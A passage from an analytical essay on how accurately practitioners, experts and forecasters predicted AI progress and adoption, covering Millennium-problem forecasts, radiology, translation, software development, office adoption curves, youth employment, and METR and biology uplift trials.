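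The experts may still be right that such experience matters in practice, since a later randomised trial found that AI models did not significantly help novices with a core set of tasks in a real laboratory. But the experts had forecast a test score, and even well-founded doubts about AI's usefulness in the laboratory are not a good reason to expect a low score.

### Whether practitioners did worse than others

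If everyone else made the same mistakes as practitioners, those mistakes are weak evidence of a bias specific to practitioners. Several groups without a stake in mathematics have made forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis or the Millennium problems. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) is a question on Metaculus, a site where anyone can make forecasts. In November 2025, its users put the chance at 38 percent. At that time, the site's forecast date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059, based on only 21 forecasters.

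The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem, or helping substantially to solve one, by 2040. The survey ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

| Who | When | Forecast |
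|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Even chance by 2050 that AI can solve a Millennium-type problem |
| Expert panel (Tetlock and Karger) | Summer 2025 | 60% by 2040 that AI solves a Millennium problem or helps substantially |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | Riemann hypothesis proved in December 2059 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Riemann hypothesis proved in the 2040s |
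| Tao | October 2026 | Riemann hypothesis proved around 2050 |
| Superforecasters (Williams) | Autumn 2026 | 10% that another Millennium problem is solved by the end of the year |
| Metaculus | November 2026, just before the proof | Riemann hypothesis proved in 2035 |

AI solved one Millennium problem in September 2026 and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, so nearly every forecast in the table was too late. The panel's 60 percent was in the right direction, but assuming an equal chance each year, it implied only about 6 percent for the twelve months in which the first solution came. Tao's guess for the Riemann hypothesis was about 15 years later than the Metaculus forecast from a few weeks afterwards. This counts against the practitioner, but only slightly, because Tao's guess was a remark in a talk or interview, while Metaculus combined many people's forecasts.

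The Metaculus date also moved suspiciously, coming forward by about 24 years in twelve months. If forecasters use all the evidence they have, nobody should be able to predict whether their next revision will be earlier or later. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that they were taking in news too slowly. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI forecasts, points out that this can happen without poor judgment, because many Metaculus users make a forecast and don't return to update it. The published date therefore lags behind what they would say if asked. He thinks their real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

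Claude's forecast was no better. Mowshowitz reproduces an answer in which Claude gave such an effort a 0.05 percent chance of success within 40 days and called any estimate above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. After the proof, a prediction market's estimate of the chance that P versus NP, another Millennium problem, would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent within about a week. Mowshowitz thinks 5 percent was too low but the jump was an overreaction.

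A few mathematicians may have had a private reason to expect an early proof. Brian Conrad, a number theorist, had spent months reading a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Ravi Vakil of Stanford released the draft on the day of Alpöge's announcement, a year earlier than planned. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it, so it is unclear how good a reason it was to expect a proof.

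The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the same questions to 169 specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions in earlier geopolitical tournaments. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

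| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the AI specialists and the superforecasters in the tournament expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. On the Olympiad question, the specialists gave the true outcome nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. So knowing the field did not lead the specialists to underestimate it more than outsiders did. However, they were forecasting a technology they study and were not asked whether it would take their own jobs, so they resemble DeepMind's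 staff more than the Go professionals.

The four AI questions are limited evidence of who forecasts better, because AI beat expectations on all of them and any group that expected faster progress was bound to look better. On the tournament's climate questions, superforecasters were closer than specialists. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, specialists expected $3.50, and it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, specialists expected 0.60 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The specialists may therefore have been closer on AI mainly because people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it, and for AI those high expectations were correct.

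Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or another that assumed no change. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. But assuming no change would have failed on all four AI questions. The group median was much more accurate than a typical member's forecast, but it showed no sign of beating the trend rule.

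## AI adoption forecasts in radiology, translation, software and offices

Most of the mathematicians were late to see what AI could do. People who forecast adoption often make the opposite mistake and assume that once a machine can do a task, people will let it. The best-known example is a prediction about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now" and that it was "completely obvious" AI would do better than radiologists within five years. He added, according to a fuller quotation in Inside Story, that it might take ten years, but that there were already plenty of radiologists.

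Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted that AI would take over the task of diagnosis, a capability forecast he was well placed to make. His advice to stop training radiologists also required an adoption forecast, which depends on what else radiologists do, who pays them and who answers for their mistakes. Gans recalls that nobody on stage objected and that he too found the argument compelling. Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input* reports that the oncologist and health policy commentator Ezekiel Emanuel also said in 2017 that radiologists would soon be out of work.

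### What radiologists expected

Radiologists accepted that AI would change their work, but most did not expect it to reduce the number of jobs. Codari, Melazzini and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of artificial intelligence on radiology*, asked members of the European Society of Radiology in late 2018 what they expected over the next five to ten years. Of the 675 who completed the survey, 218 expected more jobs, 157 expected fewer, and 300 expected no effect. They split almost evenly on whether AI would add to their workload or reduce it. More than half thought patients would not accept a report that no doctor had checked.

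*An international survey on AI in radiology in 1041 radiologists* (Huisman, Ranschaert and colleagues, 2021) found that 82 percent of radiologists and trainees expected AI to change their field within ten years. In the longer term, 78 percent expected it to act as a second reader, 47 percent expected it to partly replace radiologists, and at most 3 percent expected full replacement. Respondents named ethical and legal problems most often as a hurdle (62 percent).

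Only 2.8 percent of the society's members completed the first survey, and neither survey drew a random sample, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But both groups expected AI to become a common tool in a profession that still needed people, and so far they have been right.

Skill at reading scans may not explain the difference in forecasts. *Diagnostic radiology and its future* describes a survey of doctors in other specialties, who know how hospitals work but do not read scans for a living. Sixty percent did not expect AI to make radiologists redundant within ten years, 16 percent did, and the rest were undecided.

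Breast radiologists may have seen their own work as an exception. In Huisman and colleagues' survey, their odds of expecting partial replacement were about half those of otherwise similar colleagues. Yet breast screening is one of the areas where automation has since advanced furthest. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, writes that a certificate issued in September 2026 lets Vara's software report normal breast screens in 32 European countries without a radiologist's review. Breast radiologists had good reason for doubt, though, because an earlier generation of software had disappointed them.

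### More radiologists and more software

Three counts of American radiologists all show growth. The American College of Radiology puts it at 17.3 percent from 2014 to 2023. An economist quoted in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts it at about 10 percent over the last ten years. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* reports 12 percent from 2010 to 2022, only slightly faster than the population grew.

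Headcount responds slowly because American radiologists spend five or six years in specialist training, so those who began in 2016 could not have qualified before about 2021. Pay and vacancies respond sooner, and they also point to a shortage. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. In May 2026, 7,469 jobs were advertised, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days.

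Meanwhile, AI spread through radiology. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) list of AI medical devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, and about three-quarters of those authorised by the end of 2025 were for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs. Roughly half of American radiologists now use AI in some way (AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*). In Britain, a Royal College of Radiologists census found that the share of radiology departments using AI rose from 69 percent in 2024 to 75 percent in 2025, but that overall workload did not fall (AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*). Only 11 percent of departments used AI to draft reports, although this use most often saved them work.

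### What held replacement back

Hinton's capability forecast was only partly right. Deena Mousa explains in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that most radiology models look for one finding in one type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. The models also lose accuracy, by as much as 20 percentage points, at hospitals other than the one that supplied their training data. Among models cleared in 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38 percent had been tested at a single hospital. AI could therefore beat radiologists on a particular finding in a benchmark and still be unable to do a full day's work.

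Interpreting images is also only part of the job. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36 percent of their time on it and the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and reviewing requests. If AI halved the time spent interpreting and everything else took as long per scan as before, each scan would take 82 percent of the time it used to, so a radiologist could handle about 22 percent more. American caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, which would have used up the whole gain. The gain would be larger for radiologists who work remotely and read scans nearly all day. One who spends 90 percent of her time interpreting could handle about 82 percent more scans.

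Faster work can increase demand. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, one in Vancouver raised its radiologists' productivity by 27 percent for X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans. No radiologists lost their jobs, according to Mousa. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60 percent. Doctors who could get results in hours ordered scans they would not have ordered before. If AI makes reading scans much cheaper, radiologists will need demand to rise again, and nobody can be sure that it will rise as much.

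Law and insurance also limit the use of AI in radiology. American public insurance pays for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. The FDA demands much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor than for software that assists one. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that no doctor has checked, because one faulty program could harm many patients. The maker of IDx-DR, a program that screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor, gets around this by accepting liability if the clinic follows the label exactly. However accurate the software becomes, hospitals need approval, payment and insurance before they can use it without a doctor, just as the chip-printing machines needed the missing chemicals.

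### Adoption without capability

The reverse had happened earlier in breast screening, where doctors adopted software that did not help. The FDA approved the software, which marked suspicious areas on mammograms, in 1998 after trials in which radiologists did better with it. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began paying for it in 2001, and radiologists received $7 more for each mammogram they read with it. By 2010 they used it on about 74 percent of American mammograms.

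Results in ordinary clinics were worse than in the trials. Researchers studied 430,000 mammograms from 1998 to 2002 at 43 clinics, seven of which adopted the software. Biopsies at those seven rose by 20 percent, but the clinics did not find more cancers. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018, shortly before Huisman and colleagues ran their survey. The software would have looked successful on an adoption curve, so even rapid adoption is weak evidence that a technology works.

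The barriers that have protected radiologists are weakening. In June 2026 the FDA gave breakthrough status, which speeds up its review, to an Aidoc AI feature that would draft chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). In August Medicare approved an additional payment for another Aidoc tool, which sorts hospital patients' CT scans by urgency (Imaging Technology News, 2026, *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model*). Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". Regulators and insurers could remove the remaining barriers by changing their rules, perhaps faster than engineers could remove a technical barrier.

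Hinton has since said that he was talking only about image analysis, and that AI is making radiologists more efficient and more accurate. But his advice to stop training radiologists went further than a claim about image analysis. If medical schools had followed it, the shortage of radiologists would now be worse.

### Translation

Translators had fewer outside protections. In a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines would translate most texts as well as an untrained bilingual person within about eight years. Google switched its translation service to neural networks that same year, and its translations improved sharply.

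For *Post-editing Effort of a Novel with Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Toral, Wieling and Way had six professional translators with literary experience translate a chapter of a fantasy novel from English into Catalan. They translated some passages from scratch and corrected machine output for others. Compared with working from scratch, they were 18 percent faster when correcting output from the older, statistical kind of machine translation and 36 percent faster with the neural kind. But when Moorkens and colleagues interviewed the same translators for *Translators' Perceptions of Literary Post-editing* (2018), all six said they preferred to work from scratch, mostly because it gave them more creative freedom.

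Their preference was a reasonable judgment about the work but a poor guide to adoption, because clients and agencies often decide how a text is translated and what they will pay. Many translators understood this. In *Automation Anxiety and Translators*, Vieira (2020) studied translators' blog and forum posts and found little fear of complete replacement. Translators complained more about how businesses used machine translation.

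Translators' complaints were a better guide to what would happen to their jobs than their confidence in the quality of their work. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared 695 American local labour markets from 2010 to 2023. For each extra percentage point of growth in the use of Google Translate, translator employment grew about 0.7 percentage points more slowly. The study estimates that the country had about 28,000 fewer translation jobs than it would otherwise have had, though the number of translators need not have fallen.

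The Society of Authors, a British union whose members include literary translators, surveyed its members in January 2024. Of the translators who replied, 36 percent said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43 percent said it had reduced their income. People who had lost work may have been more likely to respond. Still, machines could reduce translators' pay without matching their work, so a translator in 2016 who thought only about whether machines could match her would have missed that risk.

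The AI researchers forecast what AI would be able to do, and the translators in Vieira's study did not say when clients would switch. Neither group can therefore be said to have forecast adoption better, although the translators did identify how the damage would happen.

### Software

Software developers adopted AI tools quickly but expected to use them for limited purposes. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 84 percent of developers used AI tools or planned to. More developers distrusted the accuracy of the output (46 percent) than trusted it (33 percent), and 64 percent did not see AI as a threat to their job. Thirty-eight percent had no plans to use agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own.

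The people who sell AI expected far more. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Anthropic's own share passed that level more than a year later. The company disclosed that Claude wrote over 90 percent of its code contributions in September 2026, as Infobae reported that October in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*

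Anthropic also reported that in the third quarter of 2026 each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If engineers wrote no more code by hand than they had in 2024, AI must have written nearly 98 percent of the total (1 − 1/45 ≈ 0.978). Neither figure measures how much useful software the company produced, since an agent can write a lot of code that a careful programmer would have left out.

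Writing code and deciding what it should do are different tasks. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. Decrypt described the findings in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* Anthropic's figure measures who wrote the code, while DeepMind's 88 percent is the share of changes in which a person had some part. Both could be true of the same company, and Anthropic's engineers also increasingly direct and review what Claude writes.

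Amodei predicted more accurately than most developers how much code machines would write, although he expected the change too soon even at his own company. Developers were more accurate about whether programming would still need people. This comparison relies on two AI laboratories, whose staff have unusually good access to the models and strong reasons to use them. A bank with 30-year-old software and strict rules on changing it may have machines write far less of its code. Developers' opinions of the tools are also imperfect evidence, since those in a 2025 trial by METR misjudged their own speed.

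Of the three trades, only in radiology were practitioners clearly right about adoption. Radiologists knew about the barriers to turning a working machine into a paid service, and those barriers are unusually strong in medicine. A client who wants a cheap translation can try one in seconds, and a software company can let an agent write code today without asking a regulator or an insurer. Radiologists' good fortune is therefore weak evidence about occupations without such protection, although Gans compares them to the canary in a coal mine, whose survival is a reassuring sign for everyone else.

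### Two curves for office work

Office work covers many occupations, so the best evidence of AI use in offices comes from repeated surveys. In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The share answering yes was 3.7 percent in September 2023, 5.4 percent in February 2024 and 9.7 percent in early August 2025.

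Surveys of workers give much higher figures. In a repeated survey of American adults, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 33 percent of workers used generative AI for their job in August 2024 and 37 percent a year later. The two series conflict less than they seem to, because employees may use a chatbot without their employer counting it as part of production, and the Census Bureau counts each firm once, whatever its size. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that people have taken up AI faster than they did the personal computer, and that at least 700 million use leading systems every week.

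None of these figures shows where use will level off. The table below gives two paths for American firms, calculated from the Census figures with the Bass model. Both start at 3.7 percent in September 2023 and reach 9.7 percent in August 2025, with p, the rate of independent adoption, set at 0.01 a year. If 80 percent of firms eventually use AI, q, the strength of other adopters' influence, must be 0.41, and if only 15 percent do, it must be 0.87.

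| Date | Census figure | Ceiling of 80% of firms | Ceiling of 15% of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| September 2024 | | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| August 2025 | 9.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| September 2026 | | 15% | 12% |
| September 2028 | | 29% | 14% |
| September 2033 | | 66% | 15% |

For two years the two paths never differ by much more than a third of a percentage point, and they miss the February 2024 figure by similar amounts. Firms' own expectations could not have distinguished between them either, because firms' answers in early 2024 implied that 6.6 percent would be using AI by the autumn, which lies between the two paths.

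One point in favour of the high-ceiling path is that its q, which measures the influence of other firms' example, is 0.41, close to the published average of 0.38. The low-ceiling path needs a q more than twice that average. But the average comes from products that succeeded, so it is biased towards the more optimistic path.

By September 2026 the paths are almost three percentage points apart, a gap that a large survey could detect. But in late 2025 the Census Bureau widened its question to cover the use of AI in any business function, and the reported share nearly doubled to about 17 percent. Because that jump reflects the new question rather than a sudden rise in use, the old and new series can't be joined directly. The technology also changed, and an adoption ceiling suited to the chatbots of 2023 may not suit the agents of 2026.

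Workers' wishes are a poor substitute for better adoption data. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) prompted 1,500 American workers to think about job security and enjoyment, then asked how much they wanted AI to take over particular tasks in their jobs. The average answer was favourable for 46.1 percent of the tasks, and the usual reason was to free up time for more valuable work.

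The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation nevertheless accounted for only 1.26 percent of Claude chatbot use. Shao and colleagues see this as a sign of unmet demand. That is uncertain without knowing how many people work in those occupations, and the usage data were from December 2024 and January 2025, slightly before most of the survey. But the gap fits what happened in radiology, where software for spotting features on scans spread much further than the report-drafting tools that saved more work. The tools that developers sell and employers buy may not be the ones workers would choose.

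Of the 28 percent of workers who expressed a negative view of the idea, 45 percent mentioned a lack of trust in AI's accuracy or reliability, and 23 percent mentioned being replaced. Shao and colleagues collected these answers in the first half of 2025, so office workers may have been judging models they no longer use.

### Young workers

If employers are replacing people with AI, the effect may appear first among people starting their careers. Employers can leave a junior post empty without dismissing anyone, and beginners often do the simpler tasks that AI handles best. The evidence from 2026 is mixed.

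*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026).

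The French results are compatible with an early effect of AI. Suppose a tenth of an occupation's workers leave each year and employers normally replace all of them. If employers then cut hiring by a fifth, total employment falls by only 2 percent in the first year, which is easy to miss in national statistics. A translator or programmer with 20 years' experience could see the same colleagues as before and conclude that nothing had changed.

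The Canadian result is a reason not to blame AI for every fall in youth hiring. Higher interest rates or a weak economy can make employers stop recruiting beginners in any occupation, and the timing overlaps with the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022. Comparing exposed with unexposed jobs, as the Stanford and French researchers did, rules out causes that affect both equally, but not a slump that hits exposed industries harder, such as the fall in technology hiring after the pandemic boom.

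## When practitioners were right, and how much weight to give them

Radiologists who doubted that AI would replace them were right, and people remember this, although they usually forget sceptics who were right. The same selection effect shaped the Go, compiler and keyhole surgery cases, in all of which the new technology succeeded.

### Forgotten doubts

In *The Shock of the Old*, the historian David Edgerton objects that histories of innovation mostly follow the early years of technologies that later became important. He thinks they should cover everything people invented at a given time, whatever became of it, because "most inventions are never used".

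In 1981, just as video recorders were catching on, the American company RCA began selling Selectavision, a video player that used the same basic principle as a record player. Unlike video recorders, it could not record. American Heritage's *Technological Turkeys* (2024) reports that RCA sold 250,000 of the machines in 1983, when it and its competitors sold four million video recorders. RCA gave up the next year, having lost $580 million. Any shop assistant who told customers in 1981 to buy a recorder instead was right, but collections of famous predictions leave out advice like that.

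An invented example shows how much this can distort the record. Suppose practitioners judge 100 new technologies, of which 20 will succeed. They dismiss 72 of the 80 that will fail and 10 of the 20 that will succeed, so 72 of their 82 dismissals, or 88 percent, are correct. Someone who later looks up only what practitioners said about the 20 successes will find the 10 wrong dismissals and none of the 72 correct ones.

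The same example shows why a trade can be at risk even when most of its dismissals are right. These practitioners missed half of the technologies that went on to change their work. Dismissing a technology that succeeds may leave a practitioner without a livelihood, a much greater loss than the time and money wasted preparing for one that fails.

### Doubtful quotations

The evidence for some famous dismissals is also unreliable. According to Quartz's list of 15 technologies that people once ridiculed or ignored, the telegraph company Western Union declined to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent for $100,000 in 1876. Quartz treats the refusal as well documented but does not vouch for the wording of an often-quoted internal memo, which said that the telephone had too many shortcomings to be a serious means of communication. The telephone of 1876 worked only over short distances, and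 the telegraph already had lines and trained operators. Western Union's managers later changed their minds and tried to enter the telephone business. Because the memo's wording is uncertain, it is poor evidence of what they expected from a better telephone.

Ken Olsen founded Digital Equipment Corporation, which sold computers to businesses. In 1977 he said he saw no reason why anyone would want a computer at home. According to Quartz, he meant a home computer controlled by a centralised system, not computing in general. That changes the meaning of the quotation, but it doesn't vindicate the company, which was slow to pursue personal computers and suffered for it.

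An accurate quotation can mislead if it leaves out which use the speaker had in mind. Pessimists Archive's *Aeroplanes, Airships and Beta Bias* traces a well-known line from 1908, in which the *Manchester Guardian* could not see a practical use for the aeroplane. The newspaper was comparing the Wright brothers' machine with airships, mainly as a military vehicle, and observed that the aeroplane flew low, carried few people and left its pilot no chance to look around. Six years later, armies were using aeroplanes for reconnaissance. Pessimists Archive calls this mistake "beta bias", which means comparing an early version of one technology with a mature version of another.

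A reader commented under the article that airships remained better than aeroplanes for long commercial flights until the end of the 1930s, and that the first non-stop commercial aeroplane service across the Atlantic began only in 1939. If so, an airship captain who said in 1908 that aeroplanes would not take his passengers for 20 years would have been right, although the newspaper was badly wrong about war. We can judge whether a dismissal was right only if it names a task and a date, and famous dismissals seldom include both.

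### Sceptics with good reasons

Some sceptics in earlier cases were right on a specific point. Programmers in 1954 rejected automatic systems that ran five or ten times slower than hand-written programs, which would have lost their employers money on ordinary work at the prices of the time. In the 1990 editorial, surgeons warned that careless use of keyhole surgery would injure and kill patients, and it did.

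*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of claims about AI and productivity, describes a firm that announced in February 2024 that its AI was doing customer-service work equal to that of 700 full-time employees. Within 15 months, the firm had backed away from the claim, cited lower quality and started hiring people again. The review records no forecasts from the customer-service workers, so we cannot credit them with predicting this, but a worker who had said that the AI's answers were not good enough would have been right about that version.

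In 2024 the International Energy Agency used expert opinion to project that the cost of geothermal power, which is electricity made from underground heat, would fall by up to 80 percent by 2035. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* covers all 514 plants that opened over seven decades, 206 of them with cost data. Worldwide, costs had risen by about 20 percent each time total capacity doubled, with a 90 percent confidence range from 3 to 41 percent.

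An 80 percent fall in cost would be hard to achieve even for solar panels, whose costs have dropped by about 34 percent with each doubling of capacity, on one estimate. At that rate, geothermal capacity would have to double about four times, growing roughly 15-fold. In 2024 the world added 0.2 gigawatts of geothermal capacity and 452 gigawatts of solar.

The researchers interviewed 51 specialists about why costs had risen. The specialists said that developers had used the hottest and most accessible sites first, that rock varies so much between places that developers learn little from one project that helps with another, and that a drilling crew needs two years to become fully effective. The interviews explain costs that had already risen, so they are not successful predictions, and forecasts for 2035 cannot be checked yet. In the United States, costs fell by 18 percent per doubling, so a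 sceptic who was right about global costs could still be wrong about one country.

These sceptics named a cause, so other people could ask how long it would last. Slow arithmetic and surgeons' lack of training were temporary obstacles, but the variability of rock is permanent. A practitioner who says only that the machine is not good enough describes its current performance, and her remark will be out of date when the next version arrives.

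### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Practitioners also overestimate new tools, even for work they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's randomised trial with 16 software developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with the Claude models of early 2025.

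The researchers also asked economists and machine-learning experts to forecast the result. The table applies each answer to a task that takes two hours without AI, which was about the average length.

| Who estimated | Change in time with AI | Two-hour task with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% | 91 minutes |
| Developers, after the study | −20% | 96 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 74 minutes |
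| Economists | −39% | 73 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 143 minutes |

The developers were closer to the truth than either group of outside experts, although they got the direction wrong. Their second estimate is more striking because they made it after doing the work. They still believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time, when it had made them take a fifth longer.

A developer never does the same task both ways, so she cannot see how long the other way would have taken. She therefore lacks the quick, clear feedback needed to develop trustworthy intuition.

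One small trial cannot settle how much AI helps. METR's margin of error ran from 2 to 39 percent more time with AI. The blog post *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* calculates that if results varied between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics, a repeat could find anything from 55 percent less time to 193 percent more. Becker and colleagues said their result did not apply to other settings or later models.

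METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers returned from the first trial, and they now took 18 percent less time with AI. New recruits took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR (2026) considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

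One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take him 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that take two hours either way. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 47 percent. If he withholds the 20-hour task from the trial, the trial finds no saving. The trial therefore missed the cases where AI helped most, through the same selection effect that leaves correct sceptics out of the historical record. For this reason, METR thinks its figures are probably lower bounds, and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before.

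Asking developers directly brings back the original problem. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making a handsome chart.

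METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more measures. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident both had exaggerated.

Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) reviewed 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants and found that results based on perception were more positive than objective ones. *Vibe Coding* finds a gap of about 70 percentage points between the largest self-reported gains and the worst independently measured result. So practitioners are not reliably pessimistic about new technology.

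### Novices in a laboratory

Biologists made a similar mistake about other people's work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, spent eight weeks trying to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus in cells. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. They could all search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading AI models.

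Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within what chance would produce. AI did seem to help with some steps. People with it succeeded at growing cells more often (69 percent against 55) and about six days sooner. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, AI made success on a typical one an estimated 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

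Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
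| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The other 30 respondents were biosecurity experts, whose forecasts fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. Virologists were furthest off, mainly because they thought beginners would do far better without AI than they did. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for someone who has never done it. Their forecast of how much AI would multiply success was the smallest in the table and the nearest to the result. The trial's pooled estimate for the core tasks was also about 1.3. This is weak evidence in the virologists' favour, since the groups are small and the trial could not rule out that AI doubled success. But it suggests that experts can judge a tool's effect sensibly and still misjudge how well its users would do without it.

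Other biologists had underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test, whereas these forecasters overestimated how much it would help with lab work. AI's high test score does not give a beginner manual skill in the lab. On computer-based biology tasks, however, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. These novices also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. AI working alone often did better still, so the novices were not using it as well as they could.

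In the laboratory, people with AI became less convinced over the weeks that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Unlike the developers, the novices got clear feedback, because they could see whether their cells survived. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource.

After learning the results, most forecasters lowered their expectations. They now expected 7 percent of the people with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. They had been too optimistic about the models of mid-2025, and now forecast that much later models would do only slightly better. They may be right, since a chatbot doesn't give people steady hands or good technique, but their forecast resembles Ke Jie's estimate of AlphaGo, which he based on the version he had just watched.

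### Experts against trend lines

If experts misjudge in both directions, a formula that simply extends past trends may do better. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, by Meng and colleagues, found that such formulas predicted 2019 energy technology costs more accurately than experts did. Both methods underestimated progress, probably because government policies and market changes sped it up. Experts were also more certain than the formulas, giving narrower ranges in their forecasts for 2030, though those forecasts cannot be checked yet.

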